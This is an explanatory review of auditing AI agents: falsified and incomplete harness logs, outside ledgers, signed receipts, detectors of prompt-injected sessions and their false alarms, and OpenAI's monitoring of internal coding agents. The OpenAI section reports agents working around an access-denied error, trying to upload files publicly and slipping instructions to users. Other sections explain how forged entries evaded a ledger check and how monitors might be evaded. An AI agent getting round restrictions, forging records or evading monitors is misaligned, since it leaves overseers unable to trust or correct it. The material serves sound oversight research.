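Dai and colleagues also audited the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including the five harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an audit log that the software only adds to, and one of these had a checksum that the software computed itself. The other 13 kept no such log.

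A language model did the auditing and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. People rechecked the team's findings on other properties of the frameworks but not this result, so it depends on the two models. The audit left out products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code.

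### Valid hash chains on false logs

To test the seal, the team added a hash chain to aider's log and then made aider falsify the log. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim, attributed to the model, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider computed the hashes from whatever it had written.

SWE-agent produced incomplete logs without any interference. It accepts only one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, or used an argument SWE-agent does not accept, it refused the reply and asked for another, but recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Of GPT-5.5's 412 tool calls, 37 were missing from the logs, and 19 of the 28 runs were missing at least one. SWE-agent had refused nearly all of these calls, so most were attempts rather than completed actions, but an auditor would still want to know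 what the model had tried to do.

The number of faulty logs depended on the model. SWE-agent's logs had errors that would mislead a reader in 4 of 28 cases with Claude Sonnet 5 and 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer who tests a harness with only one model could therefore miss a fault that is common with another.

A crash can also remove entries. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to refund $450. A separate service approves the refund, but its database crashes before saving the approval to disk. The remaining hash chain is shorter but still valid, so an auditor finds a refund that nobody seems to have approved.

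Shaw reproduced this loss with a service called Oathpost, which allows or denies agents' tool calls. When the database confirmed each entry before saving it, crashes in five test runs lost seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed verification. When Oathpost waited until each entry was on disk before answering, it lost none in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of failure. Waiting limited each customer to about 58 decisions a second on the test laptop.

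The safer setting also means that a recorded approval does not prove that the action took place. In those 70 runs, Oathpost recorded 4,548 decisions that reached the client too late and 287 that never arrived.

### How well readers notice false entries

Dai and colleagues gave logs to three model readers: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each reader also received the output of the failing test from before the run and a list of the final code changes. Sonnet named the software fault correctly in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, none exceeded 17%. An accurate log is therefore useful for working out what went wrong.

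To see whether readers could tell if a log was accurate, the team copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. Readers then judged one version at a time. Twenty people also took part. Three of them judged each version, and the majority decided.

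| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine logs. If one log in 100 were altered, about 2% of Gemini's flags and about 9% of Sonnet's would be correct. These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsy ones would be easier to catch.

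Missing entries were especially hard to notice. The team asked Sonnet and DeepSeek whether aider's logs were faithful accounts of the runs. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek did worse than chance, flagging 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both did better with the invented claim about the tests, which Sonnet flagged in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11. A reader may notice that no test output supports a claim, but a missing reply leaves nothing suspicious in the log.

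The models also overstated how much independent evidence they had. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and label those that rested on something other than the agent's own words. Sonnet gave 87% of its passages this label, but a mechanical check found that 69% qualified. Gemini labelled 96% and DeepSeek 94%, but the check found that less than half qualified for both. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore not rely on its labels to show that a finding has support beyond the agent's own words.

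### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Any harness has to call a model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues placed their second writer at those two points. A proxy, which is a program that passes messages on, recorded every request to the model and every reply. Monitoring software recorded each process that started and each file that changed. Together these records formed a ledger that the harness did not control.

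A program then split the harness's log into entries, such as a piece of the model's text, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool. It compared them with the ledger in both directions. If L is the set of entries in the ledger and R is the set in the harness's log, then:

- omitted entries = L − R (in the ledger but not in the log)
- invented entries = R − L (in the log but not in the ledger)

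If the harness changes an entry, the original appears only in the ledger (L − R) and the new version only in the log (R − L). In one SWE-agent run, the ledger held four messages from an exchange and the log held only the last two, so comparing them revealed the missing reply. In the aider test, the invented claim about passing tests had no match in the ledger.

Harnesses also legitimately write some text of their own, such as error messages, so the comparison needs a list of exemptions. The exemptions depend on where the text sits in the log and never on its wording, because a forger could copy any exempt wording.

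The team tested the comparison on logs with one altered entry. The table shows the results without access to the original, which a real auditor wouldn't have either.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs with a supposed invention |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, cline and opencode | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

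The 84 runs with GPT-5.5 are the strongest evidence, because the team fixed every rule and exemption before the runs began. In the DeepSeek runs, the team added some exemptions after seeing the logs, and without those the comparison would have wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. The figure of 52 also includes five omissions that the comparison found only after the team corrected how it read opencode's database.

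The search for omissions also flagged some of the 84 unaltered logs. It flagged 15 SWE-agent logs that really lacked tool calls, but missed four others with the same fault. It also flagged six cline logs that contained shortened copies of long files. Those six reports were accurate, but an auditor would have to work out that the shortening was harmless.

There were no false inventions in 140 unaltered logs, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, if one log in 100 were altered, about a third of the flags would be correct. But each flag points to a specific entry that an auditor can look up in the ledger, so a false alarm takes less time to check than an unexplained suspicious score.

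Dai and colleagues then gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add an invented entry that would go undetected. Of its 100 attempts, all 65 that used new text failed, and all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log succeeded. For example, after a change broke the code, a harness could repeat an earlier, true statement that the tests had passed.

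The team responded with a stricter version in which each ledger entry can match only one log entry, except for tool outputs that a harness stores twice. In the second round, the attacking model had information about this change and failed in all 50 attempts. The stricter version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline logs, while the original had flagged none.

Recording the messages added about one millisecond to each model call. The ledger needed 2.8 times as much storage as the logs it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the team kept each version. Without those extra copies it would have needed about 1.1 times as much.

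### When the harness gives the model false results

A harness can defeat the record of messages by giving the model the same false information that it writes in the log, because the comparison then finds no difference. Dai and colleagues built this case by making mini-swe-agent report failed tests as passed. The test was artificial, though an incident at OpenAI in 2026 also involved falsified transcripts.

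The record of processes exposed the false results. When a program finishes, it returns an exit code, which is normally zero for success and another number for failure. The test program had returned a failure code, while the log reported a pass. Comparing the exit code with the log caught all 11 runs in which the harness had changed a result and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

A reader with the ledger could still reach the wrong answer. In two of the runs, the software fault remained at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly said so both times when it had only the log. When it also had the ledger, it said the fault was gone, probably because the false test result now appeared in two places. So a second record helps only if somebody compares the right parts of it, in this case the exit code.

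### What the ledger can miss

The output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the record of messages does not include it. One of the two alterations missed in the 66 GPT-5.5 logs changed a final test result from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The exit code can reveal a false test result, but not a change to other text, such as a file's contents. The comparison also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, so a forger could put an invented entry there.

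The second writer must also observe everything the agent does. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could connect to the network only through the proxy, and none of the 84 runs made an outside connection. This restriction is practical for a short programming task, but an agent that browses the web and sends email needs many more connections, all of which a second writer would have to cover.

Finally, whoever runs the agent may also run the ledger and could rewrite both the log and the ledger. The model provider has its own copy of the messages. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the ledger exactly. But when the team later tested cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. A provider's copy also contains no exit codes, so it could not have exposed the false test results.

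### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

An auditor usually has to judge a claim about many actions, such as a firm's statement that a person approves every external email. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it names the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In the March emails example, a signed-in person gives the required approval through a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash.

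Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's list of grants, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries. Zhao allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. It is supported if they show that every email was captured and had a valid grant. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

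One email in the example went to a press address after a user clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window. The server's list contains no grant for that email. The policy requires a grant, and a click in the agent's own interface doesn't count as one, so if the list is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim.

Suppose instead that this email and the other two in the agent's log all had valid grants. That leaves the fourth email, which is missing from the agent's log. It has no grant either, but the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, so the verdict depends on which program sent it:

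| Program that sent the fourth email | Verdict on the March claim |
|---|---|
| The agent | Contradicted, if the list of grants is complete |
| A person's mail program | Supported, if the gateway's list is complete |
| Unknown | Undecidable |

If the firm had supplied only the agent's signed log and the list of grants, the auditor would have seen three emails, each with a valid grant, and no sign of a fourth.

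### Why a log from one party cannot support the claim

Zhao proves that this problem affects every log written only by the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it. The proof assumes that this party may leave actions out but does not invent any. It also requires the auditor's rule to be sound, so that it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The argument then compares two possible histories:

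1. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants, and records both. The claim is true.
2. In the second, the agent also sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The two logs are identical, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. The rule has to return "undecidable".

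Any log that seems to show full compliance could also result if the party committed a violation and left it out, so a sound rule can never return "supported" from such a log. Signatures, hash chains and published roots do not help, because they cover only the entries that the party chose to write. The auditor's position would be worse still if a dishonest party also invented entries.

The same log can help contradict a claim, because if the list of grants is complete, one recorded email without a grant is enough. Financial auditors make a related distinction between completeness and occurrence, where occurrence means that the recorded events happened. They test completeness by starting from outside evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation, and looking for the matching entry in the company's books.

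The proof's conclusion is hard to dispute, but it holds only if the auditor is allowed no errors. Real auditors accept some risk of error, so they can still treat a log from a well-tested harness as evidence that an agent probably complied. The proof matters most when the audited party has a reason to hide something, because the likelihood of an omission then depends on that party's honesty.

A second writer is necessary for certainty but not sufficient. The gateway's list can support the claim only if no external email can leave by another route. Zhao also requires the second writer to be outside the control of the team that runs the agent. Dai and colleagues built their ledger outside the harness, but the same operator ran both. The ledger could show the operator that a harness was unreliable, but a customer who distrusted the operator would need the provider's copies or another outside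 record.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

The service that receives an agent's request can also act as the second writer. Some receipts come from the agent's own side instead, as in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), where the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call. This stops the model from inventing a call, but the software could still issue a false receipt or leave one out.

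Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a system called Sello in which the receiving service signs instead. It works as follows:

1. The agent carries an authorisation token, which is a signed permission that also contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner.
2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service. The service checks the token and then carries out or refuses the request.
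3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with its own key.
4. The service publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log that outside parties monitor for changes.
5. The owner later searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

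In the March example, the mail gateway would issue a receipt for any email sent with the agent's token. A receipt for the fourth email would be strong evidence that the agent had sent it, even if the agent's own log omitted it.

Creating and checking receipts takes little computing time. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Each receipt occupied 467 bytes. These times don't include sending a receipt to the public log, but a service can do that after it has answered the agent.

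Adoption is a much larger obstacle, because the agent's owner gets the benefit while the service does the work. Figuera writes that no service used Sello in 2026 and that none had a reason to. Regulators could require receipts, customers could pay more for services that issue them, or payment systems could make receipts a condition of being paid. The payment protocol x402 already has an optional extension, described in *Signed Offers & Receipts*, that makes a server sign a receipt whenever it delivers what the client paid for. Sellers have their own reason to use it, since the receipt may help in a payment dispute.

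A service could also sign a false receipt, either by mistake or to help the agent's operator. xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, proposes a format in which the caller can also sign the receipt. Two signatures make it harder for either side to change its account later, but they do not help if the service and the caller collude.

Published receipts are encrypted so that only the owner can read their contents, but anyone can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. Anyone who obtains the token can find all of its receipts.

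The set of receipts may also be incomplete. If the public log returns ten receipts when there are twenty, all ten will pass every check. Owners can reduce this risk by having services publish to several logs, or by downloading a whole log and searching it themselves. It would also help to number the entries, as each outside recorder does in the design described in *HANSARD* (2026), so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. But numbering cannot reveal a request to a service that issues no receipts, and an agent that wanted to hide an action could choose such a service.

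## Detecting attacks from an agent's tool calls

Even a complete and accurate log does not show which sessions went wrong. A firm whose agents run thousands of sessions a day cannot read every log, so it may use behavioural detection to pick out suspicious sessions. Researchers published many such detectors in 2025 and 2026, mostly to catch prompt injection and similar attacks. The detectors often scored well in tests, but attacks were far more common in those tests than they are likely to be in practice.

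### Three kinds of detector on one session

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The agent makes three tool calls:

1. It opens the meeting notes.
2. It opens the payroll file, as the hidden instruction demands.
3. It emails the payroll file to an outside address.

An anomaly detector is trained only on normal sessions. If an agent opens a payroll file for the first time, the session will look unlike anything in the training data, and the detector will probably flag it. Training requires no examples of attacks, so the detector can catch new kinds of attack, but it may also flag a harmless task that the agent is doing for the first time.

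A classifier learns from sessions labelled as normal or attacked. It would flag this session if its training data included similar thefts, in which text from a private file ends up in an email, but it may miss an attack that is unlike the labelled ones.

A language model can also act as a judge. It reads the user's request and the log, then assesses whether the agent's actions served it. Summarising notes does not require emailing the payroll file, so a good judge would flag the third call.

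If the employee had asked the agent to check the notes and then send the payroll file to the firm's accountant, the same three calls would be legitimate. The anomaly detector might flag them the first time, and the classifier might flag them every time. The judge could match the email to the employee's request, but it might not be able to verify that the address was the accountant's.

### Tool names and the text of the calls

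*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests classifiers to find which parts of a log reveal an attack. The main data set, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching the web. Its agents call tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

Zavrak turned each session into a graph, in which every tool call is a point and a line joins each call to the next. Another line joins two calls if text from the start of the earlier call's response reappears in the later call's arguments. In the payroll session, such a line might join the call that read the file to the call that emailed it.

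One version of the graph contained only metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments. The other contained 768 numbers per call that represented the meaning of the arguments and the response. Zavrak gave both versions to a graph neural network, which combines information about each call with information about the calls linked to it. The AUC was about 0.64 with metadata and 0.89 with content. Most attacks in RAS-Eval change the content of a call rather than which tool the agent uses, so the metadata of an attacked session can look ordinary.

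The next table compares detectors that used the content.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught | Normal sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network (GAT) | 0.891 | 83% | 18% |
| Neural network without a graph | 0.896 | 77% | 14% |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | 0.917 | 77% | 11% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 97% | 19% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 93% | 7% |

The two best classifiers are tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees that each sort sessions by a series of yes-or-no questions. Their only inputs were the average and maximum of each number over the session, which don't capture the order of the calls, so their success came from the text and not from recognising a suspicious sequence. Their AUCs are almost equal, but at the default threshold random forest wrongly flagged more than twice as many normal sessions as the other.

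Detection also depended on the type of attack. In one run, the GraphSAGE network caught 87% of attacks that changed both the arguments and the responses, but only 37% of those that changed the arguments alone. Swapping one file name for another barely changes the numbers that represent a call. About 82% of the attacks in RAS-Eval change both, so the overall scores mostly reflect the type that is easier to detect.

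### Memorising the tasks

Researchers often split sessions at random into a training set and a test set. Zavrak found that this made the detectors look much better than they were, because sessions from the same task ended up in both sets. When Zavrak kept all the sessions of a task in the same set, the metadata detector's AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.640, and the content detector's fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

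Suppose 58 of the 60 sessions for one calendar task are attacks. A classifier can label nearly all of them correctly by recognising the task from its tools and argument hashes, without learning anything about attacks. Such a classifier will be of little use on a new task.

The size of the effect depends on the data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found almost no drop from separating the tasks in AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions. AgentDrift tasks in the same domain, such as banking, all have the same tools, so the tools reveal little about the task.

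### What RAS-Eval can show

RAS-Eval has 3,797 attacked sessions and 605 normal ones, about six to one. The AUC does not depend on this ratio, but the share of flags that are correct does. With XGBoost's error rates, about 99% of flags would be correct at this ratio. If one session in 100 were an attack, about 12% of flags would be correct.

The normal sessions are also too few to measure a low false positive rate. Each test used a fifth of the tasks, with about 120 normal sessions on average. Even a detector that flagged none of them could have an actual false positive rate of about 2.5%.

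Every attack targets one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal sessions come from eight models, so a detector could score well partly by recognising GLM-4-Flash's style. Zavrak found that the metadata did not reveal which model had produced a normal session, but the content might, since the model writes the tool-call arguments. Zavrak acknowledges this and explains that there were too few normal GLM-4-Flash sessions for a fair comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.975 score comes from detecting attacks rather than recognising the model.

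Results on a second data set, ATBench, were much weaker. Its 999 usable sessions are shorter, and about half are attacks. The best AUC was 0.784, from a random forest that caught 61% of attacks and wrongly flagged 21% of normal sessions.

### Learning only from normal sessions

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is an anomaly detector for agents with a fixed workflow. It learns from normal sessions which tools follow which, and splits the sessions into short units. A language model then writes rules for when each unit should occur. One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments, so a rule might link knee pain to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new session if the calls come in an unfamiliar order, or if they come in a familiar order but break a rule, as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. TraceAegis learns its rules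 without labelled attacks, although Zavrak lists it among the detectors that need them.

The results depended heavily on the language model. For the hospital agent, TraceAegis caught 96% of abnormal sessions with DeepSeek-V3 and 93% with Gemma 3 27B. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of normal sessions with DeepSeek and 36% with Gemma. For a purchasing agent, it wrongly flagged about 7% of normal sessions with DeepSeek.

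The team also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company used to find software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 sessions in which testers had tampered with the sequence of steps. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a field result, but testers planted the attacks, and the team did not report a false positive rate for the agent's everyday work. The agent also followed the same five stages each time, whereas an office assistant that takes arbitrary requests has far fewer fixed sequences from which to learn rules.

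Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, allow for more variety. Their software turns each session into a graph and then into a list of numbers, z. It sorts 4,494 normal sessions into 150 clusters, each with a centre c_k. The score of a new session is its squared distance from the nearest centre:

S = min_k ‖z − c_k‖²

The threshold is set so that just under 1% of the normal training sessions exceed it. Using many clusters helps because normal work takes many forms. With only one cluster, the detector caught about a third fewer anomalies.

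Skynet wrongly flagged 5 of 562 normal test sessions (0.89%). It caught every anomaly in two data sets and 82.7% of those in ATBench. However, the normal sessions came from a different collection than the anomalies. Many of the normal sessions involve simulated housework, science experiments or shopping, while one set of anomalies comes from safety tests. The detector may have learned to tell the collections apart, as a media detector can learn to recognise JPEG compression. A stronger test would use normal and attacked sessions from the same agents doing the same jobs.

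Zhang and colleagues also retested TraceAegis, using their own graphs as input. It caught 96% of the anomalies in the safety tests but only 35% of those in ATBench. A rival team's adaptation may understate how well TraceAegis can perform, but the result is consistent with its being designed for fixed workflows.

### Language models as judges

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) reports a much higher false positive rate. Del Rosario trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on security material, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The model answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly. When tested on 30 session logs, half of them normal, it cleared none of the 15 normal sessions. It labelled 10 of them malicious, which gives the often-quoted false positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five "suspicious".

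With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. The model mistakenly flagged data theft when an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. Del Rosario then added two worked examples and a reminder that most business sessions are harmless, but the results did not change. The mistakes probably arose because the training data contained too few normal sessions, which better instructions could not make up for.

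In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used more balanced data. They took more than 30,000 successful agent runs, inserted an error into a copy of each and had a language model continue from there. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find the errors. It caught about 82% of the faulty runs, and about 83% of the runs it flagged were faulty. The same model without this training caught 69%, and another small model caught 28%.

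The errors TrajAD covers include wrong tool arguments, pointless loops and carrying on after the task is finished, but not attacks. An agent could steal the payroll file without making any of these errors. TrajAD could still help with faulty sessions, because it is also meant to identify the step where the session went wrong. It did so in 54% of cases, while the untrained models all stayed below 10%.

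A judge detects attacks better when it is given the agent's purpose. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a judge that receives a profile of this purpose along with the log. It had an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.843 for a judge that had only the log. Meta's AlignmentCheck, a judge that compares each action with the user's request, had an AUC of about 0.91 in the same test.

### False alarms at the scale of a large firm

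Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors, including those of TraceAegis, TrajAD and Zavrak. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. Only one evaluation included attackers who adapt to the detector.

Real attacks are probably much rarer. Suppose 10 sessions in 100,000 contain attacks, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Axelsson described this problem for computer networks in the 1990s.

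The next table applies published error rates to the same 100,000 sessions. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the detectors.

| Detector and test | Bad sessions caught, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet, ATBench anomalies | 8 | 890 |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, hospital agent | 10 | about 3,300 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 9 | 3,800 |
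| XGBoost, RAS-Eval | 9 | 7,100 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 9 | 17,300 |
| Del Rosario's model, 30 logs | 6 | 66,700 |

A detector that catches nine of the ten attacks can wrongly flag only about one normal session in 11,000 if half of its alarms are to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 30,000 normal sessions with no false alarms. None of these studies tested more than a few thousand.

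The false alarm rate also depends on the type of harmless session. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple classifier with an AUC of 0.879. It wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 11.7% of its alarms would be correct when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% when all were hard negatives. With the test's mix of the two, there were 12 false alarms for every correct one. A firm whose agents often handle payroll or security work should therefore expect more false alarms than a benchmark suggests.

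### When the agent changes

A detector learns what is normal at one time, but firms keep giving their agents new tools, tasks and models. Abbasi and colleagues simulated new tools by hiding the names of familiar ones during testing. The AUC of one detector, which used the sequence of tool names, fell from 0.936 with every name visible to 0.674 with every name hidden, and its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept the false positive rate at 7% or below, but the AUC still fell to 0.794.

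Five detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs in simulated workplaces, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The one that read the full text had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift. Part of the reason for the drop is that "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's normal training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones. The detector had learned signs of how the data were made, as had the media detectors that failed on fakes in circulation.

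AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, had an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. It may transfer better because it checks whether an action serves the user's request, which applies to any tool. However, Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate it, so the result may be somewhat inflated. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, its false positive rate was 3.8% on AgentDojo and 31% on AgentDrift.

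*AgentShield* (2026) reports a classifier that did carry over to new models. Its developers gave agents decoy tools that no legitimate task requires, and labelled any session that used one as an attack. The classifier was trained on GPT sessions labelled this way, and it raised no false alarms on sessions from Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. But the labels cover only attacks that use a decoy. The payroll theft used ordinary file and email tools, so this method would not have labelled it an attack.

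Even scanners that look for hidden instructions in a single tool response can fail on unfamiliar material. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that the ProtectAI v2 scanner wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30% of harmless tool responses in AgentDojo. Because a task usually involves several responses, the scanner would have stopped 69% of legitimate tasks.

A firm can reset the threshold using its own recent sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues did this with 200 unlabelled sessions, the number of alarms fell, but the sequence detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. A firm can also retrain the detector on recent sessions, but if those include an unnoticed attack, the detector may learn to treat it as normal. This risk is especially high for TraceAegis because it never discards a relationship it has learned between tools.

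### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Some attacks produce the same sequence of calls as normal work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks that plant false information in an agent's long-term memory. The agent later retrieves it and, for example, sends an email to the attacker. A detector can look for a memory lookup followed by an email, but agents also look up a colleague's address before writing to them. Across 13 language models, this rule wrongly flagged 25% to 58% of normal sessions. If one session in 100 were an attack, at most 4% of the alarms would be correct.

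In Leong's test, a check for outside recipient addresses flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails. A check that required both signs still flagged 45%.

Raising the alarm threshold doesn't necessarily help. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a classifier trained on labelled attacks that raised 14 false alarms in one test, mostly on routine browsing and coding. The classifier gave 12 of them a probability of attack above 99%. A threshold high enough to exclude those 12 would also miss many real attacks.

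*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an extreme case from a related problem, finding unauthorised agents on office computers. An agent and an ordinary program ran the same script with the same pattern of connections and differed only in the remote service they connected to, so no detector that ignored the service's identity could distinguish them. The paper argues that the question is whether the firm authorised the tool, which behaviour cannot show. The payroll email also raises a question of authorisation, which a signed approval naming the recipient and the file would settle better than any analysis of the calls.

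### The cost of review

*Detecting Shadow AI* estimates that a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. At five minutes each, 1,000 false alarms would take 83 hours to review. If the 100,000 sessions all happened in one day, the firm would need about ten full-time reviewers to find nine attacks. With XGBoost's error rate on RAS-Eval, it would need more than 70.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes a way to save time by ranking which alarms people should examine first. The ranking does not cancel any alarms, so a mistake in it delays a review but does not hide an attack.

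A firm could also use a language model to check the alarms from a detector that is cheap to run. At its error rates on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about 38 and keep eight of the nine correct ones. At its error rate on AgentDrift, more than 300 false alarms would remain. Both estimates optimistically assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless session that resembles an attack may mislead both.

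Most of these designs review a session after the event. Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so it can run only after the payroll file has left the firm. Skynet can recalculate its score after each step, usually in about a tenth of a second or less, but at its false positive rate, automatic blocking would interrupt hundreds of honest sessions for every few attacks it stopped.

Privacy is another barrier because detectors and reviewers may have to read customers' messages and files. Zavrak notes that a firm that cannot allow this may have to rely on metadata alone, with an AUC of about 0.64.

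## OpenAI's agents in 2026: monitoring in use and falsified transcripts

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the coding agents its employees use, across far more sessions than the published tests of agent detectors covered. Marcus Williams, who works on this monitoring, described it in *How we monitor internal coding agents* (March 2026). The monitor was then GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It read 99.9% of internal coding traffic and had access to everything the agents saw and did, including their tool calls and chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts).

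The monitor reads a session within 30 minutes of its end, gives it a category and a severity, and passes suspicious cases to people. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports these figures from OpenAI's announcement:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Time in use | Five months |
| Sessions read | Tens of millions |
| Traffic outside the monitoring | Under 0.1%, mainly from custom or local setups |
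| Moderate-severity alerts | About 1,000, many from deliberate tests by staff |
| Highest-severity alerts from real sessions | None |

The monitor found agents that tried to get around restrictions, upload files to the public internet or slip instructions to their users. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such cases rarer but did not end them. Williams reported no real examples of sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) or sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

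### What the alert counts leave out

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 0.89% of sessions, as Skynet did in its test, 20 million sessions would have produced about 178,000 false alarms. OpenAI's monitor evidently raises far fewer alerts of this severity, perhaps because it is accurate, or perhaps because it flags only the most obvious cases.

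The count alone can't settle which. Suppose 500 of the alerts were genuine. If the monitor catches 90% of bad sessions, there were about 556 in total, but if it catches 10%, there were 5,000. The absence of highest-severity alerts has the same weakness. If the monitor catches each such session with probability p, and n of them occurred, the chance of no alert at all is

(1 − p)^n

If there are ten such sessions and the monitor has a 50% chance of catching each one, the chance of zero alerts is about 0.1%, but it rises to 60% if the monitor has only a 5% chance of catching each. Zero alerts are therefore reassuring only if the catch rate, p, is known, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic.

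OpenAI does have some evidence about missed cases. The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. But employees only report what they notice, so this comparison leaves out anything that both they and the monitor missed. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, although OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several respects.

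A reader of Williams's post asked how OpenAI tests the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. Williams replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack, and that current models would probably reveal the plan in their chain of thought, but added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was now a high priority. The point about chain of thought holds only if the monitor is switched on and can read the reasoning of the agents it checks.

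### Whether a model will report its own kind

Another reader objected to using OpenAI's latest model to monitor agents that run on the same model, because a scheming model might not report itself. Williams shared this concern, but thought the most powerful models were still the best monitors for now, since the main fault they had seen in agents was an obsession with completing the task. OpenAI also checks every session several times with different monitors, including older models.

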